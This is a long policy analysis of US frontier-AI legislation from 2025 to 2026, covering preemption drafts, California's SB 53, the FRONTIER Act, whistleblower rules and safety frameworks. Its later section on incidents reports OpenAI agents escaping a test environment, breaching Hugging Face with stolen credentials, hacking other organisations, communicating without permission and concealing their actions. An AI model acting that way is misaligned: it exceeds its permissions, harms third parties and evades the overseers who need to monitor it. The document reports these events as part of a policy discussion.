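States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI. They could restrict how therapists use chatbots or keep AI out of classrooms, and their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply. The bar on states would end after three years but the federal disclosure duties would stay, which favours supporters of disclosure.

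The disclosure clause would probably have suspended SB 53's publishing rules. This is uncertain because the clause stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and California had already passed its law. If the rules were suspended, there might have been no law requiring a safety framework for up to six months, because developers would have had 180 days to publish their first federal documents.

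The draft has a bigger gap in the other direction, because none of the four areas covers a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in New York's RAISE Act, which was then waiting for Governor Hochul's decision. Ball wrote in the essay that states could not make developers change their systems just to serve local customers, but the draft does not go that far. Read literally, it would stop a state from asking a developer for a safety report but still let the state forbid the release. Congress would surely have noticed this, and if it had extended the bar on state laws to close the gap, safety advocates would have had to give up considerably more than the draft asked.

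### Whether disclosure was a fair price

Ball addressed much of his argument to the companies and their allies. He thought the evidence that frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or misuse biology justified modest action, but that detailed rules for preventing this would do more harm than good. Most frontier developers already wrote safety frameworks, and only a few large companies would face both disclosure duties. He called the duties "as modest a cost to bear" as anyone could hope for in return for three years of preemption. He added that the number and variety of state laws would distract and limit the industry even if the laws never conflicted.

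The argument is persuasive for the companies, but it also implies that safety advocates would gain little. If disclosure is a small burden because developers already publish most of the documents, then a law requiring it mainly guarantees that they will keep publishing them. People worried about discriminatory hiring software or AI-set prices would get nothing in return for the state laws they lost.

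Alexander (2025), in *Links For October 2025*, read the draft as an attempt to win the AI safety members away from the coalition that had defeated the moratorium. He quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who liked the basic idea but wanted something considerably stronger, especially on outside audits.

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht urged safety advocates to negotiate anyway. He expected voters' worries about jobs and children to dominate AI politics soon. Groups concerned with those issues had been glad to help defeat the moratorium, but he saw no reason for them to use their influence on catastrophic risk. A new industry-backed political fund with $100 million could then defeat the safety clauses of larger bills one by one. Even so, he thought that writing SB 53 into federal law would not be enough to persuade the advocates, since they already had SB 53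 and saw little danger of losing it. He suggested adding light testing before release, or some minimal company-based regulation.

In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht writes that many private conversations that autumn at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, were about an exchange like this one. He met few people there who would have refused such a deal if they could have simply enacted it. But each side suspected the other of bargaining in bad faith, and many had fought each other over SB 1047.

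Leicht's warning was about Congress, and safety advocates soon had an alternative in the states. In July 2026 Illinois enacted mandatory audits, which Ball's draft did not include, and the law's supporters gave up no state powers to get them. In at least that respect, advocates who waited did better than they would have under the draft, though a later federal law could still override the audit requirement.

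Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the substance. Its November 2025 paper called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. The paper does not discuss Ball's draft, but its criticisms largely apply, because he built on the same law. Besides the lack of any systematic check on compliance, it identified three gaps:

- A company could comply while announcing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new version.
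- California amends its laws often, but Congress may take years to update one, so a federal agency should be able to change which companies and incidents the law covers.
- Nobody would have the power to act in an emergency. A company could identify a catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no legal duty to reduce it.

Ball's stopping conditions address a small part of the first complaint, and the FTC's rule-making power addresses a small part of the second, though the agency could not change the thresholds. The draft does not address the third, which is also the hardest for Ball to accept, since emergency powers would let officials overrule a company's judgement about its own model. His three-year limit does reduce the risk of locking in a weak standard, because states could impose stronger rules again once it expired.

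### Matching preemption to what replaces it

Bullock proposed that in any such exchange, Congress should displace about as much state law as it replaces. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers, for example, could override state laws on both subjects but leave state laws on self-driving cars in place. He argued that American governments had always divided authority over new technologies gradually, as problems appeared. Someone writing a few years after the invention of the airplane could not have decided who should regulate airport noise, because modern airports did not yet exist.

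Ball's draft partly passes this test. Its federal disclosure duties match the state disclosure laws it would suspend, and the annex on minors partly matches the mental health category. It would put nothing in place of state laws on pricing or discrimination. Bullock accepted that Congress may sometimes choose to leave a subject unregulated, if it does so deliberately and for a narrow category. He thought Ball had defined the categories better than other public proposals and had struck roughly the right balance, but he found the mental health category far too broad. He also wrote that three years might be too long, since ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier, and suggested two.

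There is also a legal reason for matching. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. An opponent could invoke this ruling because the draft sets no rules on pricing or discrimination, though a court might decide that the disclosure duties were enough.

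Two cases in which Congress replaced state labelling laws are the closest precedents for trading disclosure for preemption. When states began drafting nutrition labels in the late 1980s, food manufacturers asked for one national rule. Congress wrote a strict one and let states enforce it but not change it. Congress later replaced Vermont's 2014 law on labels for genetically modified food with a much weaker federal standard. Ball's draft falls somewhere between the two, and would have been closer to the nutrition rule if states could have enforced it.

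### Preemption with no new duties

Some of Ball's usual allies saw no need to accept new federal duties in exchange for preemption. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) had asked Congress in April 2025 to override state AI rules or, failing that, to pause new federal, state and local rules. The pause would protect small companies and open-source developers while officials learned which problems deserved attention. Ball also called his three-year bar a "learning period", but he combined it with new federal duties. By September Thierer had softened slightly, telling Congress that it could consider transparency requirements as one possible light-touch rule.

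Others argued that Congress could preempt state AI laws without regulating AI itself. The opinion piece in The Washington Times took that view in 2024, using the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as its model. Frazier and Thierer cited the same act, along with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, to show that Congress had blocked state rules before without creating a new regulatory regime. But the 1998 act concerned a narrow class of taxes, while the moratorium would have covered nearly every state law aimed at AI. These precedents therefore support preempting specific rules much better than preempting a whole subject.

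In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, a coalition of free-market groups asked for temporary preemption first, to give Congress time to write a national framework. Bullock objected to this approach because once state laws are preempted, Congress has less reason to act, and nobody learns from experience which state rules are useful and which are burdensome.

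Ball's draft also better suits the purpose Thierer gave for a learning period. If companies have no duty to disclose anything during the pause, officials can learn only what companies choose to tell them.

In late November 2025, Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption quickly, this time in the annual defence bill. Reason (2025) reported in early December that several House conservatives opposed it as federal overreach and that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had said the bill was not the best place for it. Blackburn and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, were still obstacles in the Senate. In December, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), but by the end of the year Congress had adopted neither Ball's exchange nor preemption by itself.

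## Federal bills of 2025 and 2026

Ball's October 2025 draft had no whistleblower clause, but Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act earlier that year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) described him as the driving force behind the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

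### Grassley's whistleblower bill

Grassley's bill would protect employees of AI companies who tell an appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The protection would apply even if the company had broken no law, which LawAI considered the bill's most important feature. Federal law has few rules on how to build frontier models, so an employee who finds a serious danger may have no violation to report. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought it very plausible that legal work on frontier models could create risks the government should know about. He called the bill the gold standard for federal legislation on AI whistleblowers.

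California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report such dangers, but Grassley's bill would protect more of a company's staff and apply in every state. It would protect reports to the government, the route Ball and Kokotajlo both preferred in 2024.

A second Senate bill of 2025 went much further than disclosure. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before developers could sell them. Testing would be compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

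### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill to preempt state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. The model, announced in April 2026, had alarmed officials in both parties because it could carry out cyberattacks. On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to invite comments before any formal introduction.

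Much of the draft concerned other subjects, such as AI lessons in schools and labour market data. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft absorbed several existing bipartisan bills. The part on frontier models built on state law, and Bullock found that some of its disclosure rules copied SB 53 almost word for word. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year would have to publish safety frameworks. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

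The draft also went beyond the state laws by creating licensed auditors, which it called independent verification organizations. In Illinois, auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The federal auditors would also judge whether the company was doing enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year.

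In return, states could not for three years enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate the use and deployment of AI.

Both sponsors made substantial concessions. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted disclosure duties, auditors and a stronger federal agency. Trahan accepted broad preemption, although she had favoured more oversight of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running advertisements in her state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

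### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

Bullock thought the draft's federal duties were the best proposed so far, mainly because officials could write detailed rules to support them. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing very little. His example was Elon Musk's xAI, whose framework describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks.

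Bullock thought auditing needed federal rules even more. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors, and companies choose and pay their own auditors. He expected auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of auditors who did poor work.

Bullock also wanted the federal government to start building expertise before it needed it. His argument gained support on June 12, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock objected that officials had improvised the decision with powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process. He took no position on whether the decision was wise.

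His case depends on the Commerce Department doing the work well, and he acknowledged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. The draft also did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

Bullock considered the whistleblower section seriously defective because it protected only employees who reported violations of federal law. State laws, including California's, already protect such reports. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, called this section the draft's best-considered provision because it applied to the whole industry, had no end date and gave employees rights they could not sign away. Bullock's objection matters more for frontier safety, since applying the section to the whole industry does not help an employee who reports something it does not protect.

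Bullock's main objection was to the preemption clause. Some commentators thought it would displace only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but he expected courts to consider what a state law did in practice, as the Supreme Court had when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court reasoned that the sales ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate. By the same logic, a state rule for businesses that run chatbots might count as regulating development if they could comply only by having the model retrained.

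On that reading, the draft would almost certainly void Colorado's rules on automated decisions and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also void some state laws on chatbots and children. A document from Trahan's office supports a fairly broad reading, because it lists California laws on training data and watermarks among those the draft would preempt in whole or in part. Bullock worried even more about laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI became more capable.

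He concluded that the draft, as written, would do more harm than good. He would have considered it a reasonable compromise if it had preempted only state laws on the subjects the new federal rules covered.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* reported that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause.

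### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and their four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Capitol Releases described it as a reworking of the draft after seven weeks of comments.

| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in revenue in a year | At least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months |
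| Federal overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report violations of federal law | No section |
| State laws preempted | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on three subjects |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

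The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents and publish a model card when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- **Large frontier developers** meet the spending and revenue tests in the table, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
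- **Very large frontier developers** have spent at least $10 billion on AI development and earned more than $5 billion over 36 months. They must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

A company must pass the revenue test as well as the spending test, so one with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. Ball's draft would have covered it. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, wants either test to be enough for the top tier. He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the training-compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally capable models with less compute. A company that trained only models that each used less than 10^26 operations would escape the act altogether.

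### Auditors, verifiers and emergency orders

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted records and interview staff. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

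The licensed verifier reports to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months on whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, including the risk from models it uses only internally. The act defines the risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This standard is loose, since a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a substantial chance of mass casualties.

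If the verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A company could apparently answer that it intends to do nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the penalty clause for this part of the act does not mention breaches of those rules. The sponsors have therefore only partly fixed the weakness Bullock found in the June draft.

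King argues that verifiers would compete to do rigorous work because companies would avoid slow or incompetent ones. But companies might also avoid strict ones. The act's main safeguard against this is that the Commerce Department can revoke a verifier's licence, for example if the models it approved turn out to be unacceptably risky. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because verifiers are immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proves willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

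In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed instead that the government do the checking first, because no mature market of private verifiers exists, and gradually hand the work over to them. Checking might start sooner this way, but the plan would bring back the government testers Ball had objected to.

The act's rules on reporting incidents are stricter than those in California's law. A developer would have to report within 72 hours if a frontier model's weights were stolen or if it lost control of a model, even if nobody had been hurt. The reports would be confidential, and the public would see only an anonymised yearly summary.

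The act's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Companies that disobeyed an order could face penalties of $10 million a day, and individuals who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

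The act creates a broader power than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. The Secretary could therefore argue that a present risk is enough, even if the disaster is years away. The act also makes these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on this ground. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though they might still impose them by giving a different reason.

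### How it would preempt state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own AI purchases.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers them, because all three are already enacted and King describes the clause as covering new state rules. A court would probably follow the sponsors' stated purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming the laws in the act.

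This preemption covers the same subjects as the new federal duties, so it is close to the exchange Bullock had recommended. He called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, judged the bill meaningfully better than the June draft.

Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that preemption would start immediately and never end, while the private verifiers might take years to become established. The act's deadlines support the complaint. Developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. During those periods, the state duties might already be void.

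The group also warned that the clause could reach laws about ordinary harm to patients and consumers. The text gives some support for this concern, because it defines incident reporting to cover "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and defines a developer to include anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state might lose a law that requires the developer of a diagnostic tool to report errors that injured patients, although the definition's heading mentions only frontier AI. Adding the word "catastrophic" before "safety" would mostly solve this.

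Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained that companies would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified its release. This complaint is not quite fair to the top tier, where a verifier gives its own judgement, but the company still makes the final decision unless the Secretary issues an emergency order.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also warned that preemption could outlast the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, for example as a violation of free speech, states would still be unable to pass their own. One extra sentence could end preemption in that case.

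The act leaves states more room in other respects. As in Ball's draft, none of the listed areas covers a simple ban on releasing dangerous models, so a state could apparently still enact one. State whistleblower laws would probably remain in force. An engineer in California could report a broken safety promise as a violation of the federal act, and state law would protect her. Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law would still depend on the state.

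### Rival plans and the 2026 elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. In September, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but did not expect a quick result (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

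Just before the June draft appeared, President Trump issued an executive order with a much lighter approach, setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. The National Security Agency was to lead tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The results may inform officials, but the public has no right to see them.

By October, Senator Maria Cantwell had also proposed a framework for frontier AI. She would normally become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee if her party won the Senate. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepted that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws.

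Trahan's party, the Democrats, won in November and will control both chambers from January 2027, Smith and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. They thought the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. If Trahan and Obernolte reintroduce it, she will be in the majority and he will not, so she may have less reason to accept permanent preemption.

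### Ball and Kokotajlo in 2026

The FRONTIER Act resembles Ball's October 2025 draft more closely than the June version did. Both the bill and his draft cover companies that have spent $1 billion over 36 months, including affiliates' spending, and bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in a short list of areas while leaving general laws and rules for users in place. Given these similarities, the drafters had probably read his text, although the sponsors' summary does not credit him. The bill omits Ball's model spec requirement.

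King, who also endorsed the bill, works at the think tank Ball joined after leaving the White House. He traces the idea of licensed private verifiers to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which government sets the goals and private regulators compete to meet them. Their proposal is close to the private governance Ball had described to Kokotajlo in 2024. But Ball had not wanted officials to judge whether a safety plan was good enough, whereas under this bill they would set minimum requirements for the plans and could halt a model.

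Ball now works at OpenAI, which the bill would almost certainly place in the top tier because of its size, so he has a professional interest in how such laws turn out.

Kokotajlo has moved towards much wider disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, like the 2024 op-ed, lets companies keep trade secrets out of what they publish, while his group's AI 2040 plan addresses who should see those secrets and the data centres. This fits his wish to slow AI research. Outsiders would need something like that access to tell whether companies had slowed down, because a published safety framework would not show what the companies were training.

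## What the disclosure laws have produced since January 2026

Of the three state disclosure laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in 2026, because the New York and Illinois laws start in 2027. By early December, large developers had published safety frameworks to comply with SB 53, and a watchdog group had used the law to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework. California had also opened a confidential channel for reporting incidents. But the public learned about Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's runaway agents mainly from company announcements, outside researchers and the press.

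### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says the document covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. According to TensorFeed, OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

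A company that has both a binding document and a voluntary policy can set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy without risking a penalty each time it falls short. It can also keep its most demanding promises out of the binding document. An employee who reports a breach of one of those promises may then have to show that the company misled the public about catastrophic risk, or that its conduct is dangerous.

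The frameworks vary greatly in how detailed they are. To address the risk that a model will escape human control, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to add safeguards if a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. These must guard against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. A reader can therefore ask whether a model crossed that line and whether OpenAI added the safeguards. The brief, general framework from xAI that Bullock criticised gives a reader much less to check.

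SB 53 does little to close that gap. While the bill was pending, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. Bullock sees no realistic way to use the law to make xAI match its competitors. New York's financial regulator will have some power to write detailed rules, but Bullock doubts it could police California software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

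### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A detailed framework also exposes a company to more criticism than a vague one. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high" cybersecurity threshold, but the group said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented the required safeguards against misalignment before release. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

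OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI did not think this model had that autonomy. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, objected that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release, instead of calling its criteria ambiguous.

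No court or state official has publicly decided who was right. Encode's objection is strong because SB 53 already lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. A company that can instead reinterpret an unclear promise in a model's safety report has less reason to write clear promises. Still, OpenAI had published its interpretation with the model, before the complaint.

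Sceptics can read the dispute as evidence that companies can formally meet the law's requirements while deciding for themselves what those requirements mean. But it is also the best example the law's supporters have. A group with no inside access compared OpenAI's promise with its release documents, found a possible breach, and got a public answer. Disclosure worked roughly as Ball and Kokotajlo had hoped, but only because OpenAI's promise was specific. The group could not have done the same with a framework as general as xAI's.

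It is harder to tell how much SB 53 itself added. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before SB 53 and would probably have continued to do so for a while without it. The law's effect would be clearest if it had stopped a company from withdrawing its framework, but no such case is publicly known.

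The claim that SB 53 laid a basis for later rules has better support. New York, Illinois and the drafters of the June 2026 federal bill all borrowed from its text, and CSIS thinks the state laws could serve as a model for federal law. Legislators evidently found the text useful, though most copied it before there was much evidence of how well it worked.

### Mythos and the announcement of new capabilities

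Anthropic at first restricted access to Mythos, the model whose skill at cyberattacks had alarmed officials in April 2026. It built a defensive security programme, Project Glasswing, around a version called Claude Mythos Preview. On June 2 it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). By mid-June Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 and then suspended access to it.

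The public therefore knew about the capability about two months before Anthropic released a model of this class more widely. That is considerably better than the secrecy Kokotajlo feared, but it falls short of his and Ball's 2024 proposal that developers announce a major capability when they first observe it. Anthropic announced Mythos once it had a model ready for selected users.

SB 53 deserves only limited credit because it requires no announcement before release. Giving a model to outside organisations for their own use probably counts as a release, so Anthropic may have had to publish a transparency report by then. The report does not have to include the date testers first noticed the capability, so the public can measure the delay only if the company volunteers it.

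The Mythos announcement disclosed a concrete capability, and it seems to have changed Trump administration officials' positions more than years of general warnings had. That is some of the best evidence yet for the 2024 op-ed's argument that deliberation depends on disclosure. According to Bullock, the officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. After the announcement, they called for voluntary government testing and considered compulsory licensing before release, similar to the approval required for medicines.

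Anthropic's example might also discourage other companies from announcing dangerous capabilities. About two months after its announcement, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bullock writes that a particular vulnerability prompted the decision, so the government was not simply punishing Anthropic for being open. A competitor could still conclude that such an announcement invites government intervention. If announcements are voluntary, the most candid company bears that risk alone, which is a reason to make them compulsory.

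Disclosure was less orderly for OpenAI's Astra model. On September 1, The Information, a technology publication, reported security concerns about a secret technique behind the model. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one issue was whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed denied leaking the concerns. At least for a time, the public depended on a journalist for information about a safety problem that, under the op-ed's approach, developers would have explained themselves.

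### Incidents during testing

The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. There is no public count of the reports yet, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

The year's best-known incident became public in July, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that over the summer OpenAI's agents hacked into several companies,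 communicated with each other without permission and tried to hide what they had done.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. As far as is known, nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's deception clause could apply. It might cover agents that hide evidence of their actions, if the concealment materially increased catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reasonably argue either side, and because the reports are confidential, the public cannot find out whether it filed one.

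A law that leaves this in doubt has a serious weakness. An AI system that breaks out of a test and into another company's servers is close to what SB 53's supporters meant when they warned about loss of control. SB 1047's definition, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request, fits the breach better.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were uneven. It revealed the Hugging Face breach the same summer and let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August. But the two groups had only six days to investigate, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, and critics thought both the time and the access inadequate. The groups also called their investigation brief.

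OpenAI handled another case much worse. Its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it. Around the end of September, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity", including a second case in which its agents targeted the Australian government. It conceded that it needed clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

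If nobody outside OpenAI had found the German site, the public might still not know about it. Confidential reports can help officials see a pattern, but they don't let the owner of a hacked website defend it or other researchers learn from the failure. Bommasani and colleagues had generally preferred publication to private reports for similar reasons, and the first year's record supports that preference.

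### Model specs

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution remain the leading examples of published model specs. Both companies published them before SB 53 existed, and no American law requires them to keep publishing them. The state laws have had less visible effect on the publication of model specs than on Ball and Kokotajlo's other three measures.

The incidents of 2026 also show the limits of a spec, since it was clear without one that OpenAI had not intended its agents to steal credentials from another company. A group of House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that the incidents appeared "to stem from alignment issues", meaning a gap between what the company wanted and what its models did.

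### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed programmes on the safety team. Nathan Labenz warned Ball and Kokotajlo in 2024 that a company might get rid of the employees most likely to report it. The three researchers describe their dismissals in similar terms.

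OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns but did not publish the details. Nolan, citing Bloomberg, reports that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

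The researchers give different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak was told, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Wang was told that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that IT had not removed it when she asked.

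Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. This fits OpenAI's concern about unofficial channels, but it does not show that the researchers shared anything confidential.

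Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken rules, and OpenAI may have enforced those rules more strictly because the researchers dealt with outsiders. Without the messages or a written statement of reasons, people outside the company cannot determine why OpenAI dismissed them. The researchers' claim that their dismissals frightened their former colleagues is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive was, since the remaining staff cannot tell exactly which conduct would get them fired.

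There is no public record of any of the three bringing a claim under SB 53 or any other statute. SB 53 would probably help them little if the dispute is only about what they told outside groups. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) explains that the law's new section protects reports to officials and to suitable people inside the company. METR and Redwood are neither, although OpenAI had invited both in. Bullock, quoted by Nolan, knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

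His view is defensible as a general rule, because a company could hardly keep secrets if employees could share them with any group they trusted. It works less well for evaluators that the company itself has asked to investigate an accident. Their findings depend on employees speaking frankly, and employees may hold back if a misjudged message can end their careers. A narrow protection for good-faith communication with invited investigators would address that fear without giving staff a general right to share company secrets.

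Two other OpenAI employees came closer to making the kind of report SB 53 was meant to protect. They warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report cited in the House Democrats' letter. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On October 29, the date of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Those monitors were built with the benefit of hindsight, but the result suggests that executives should have responded better to the warning. SB 53 can protect employees who give such warnings from retaliation, but it does not require executives to act on them.

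The law's critics had expected its protections to be too narrow. San Francisco Public Press pointed out that the law would not have protected many well-known insiders from being fired, because it did not cover their job titles or because they had caught a problem before it did any harm. Some early supporters, including the whistleblower organisation The Signals Network, regretted the cuts to the final bill.

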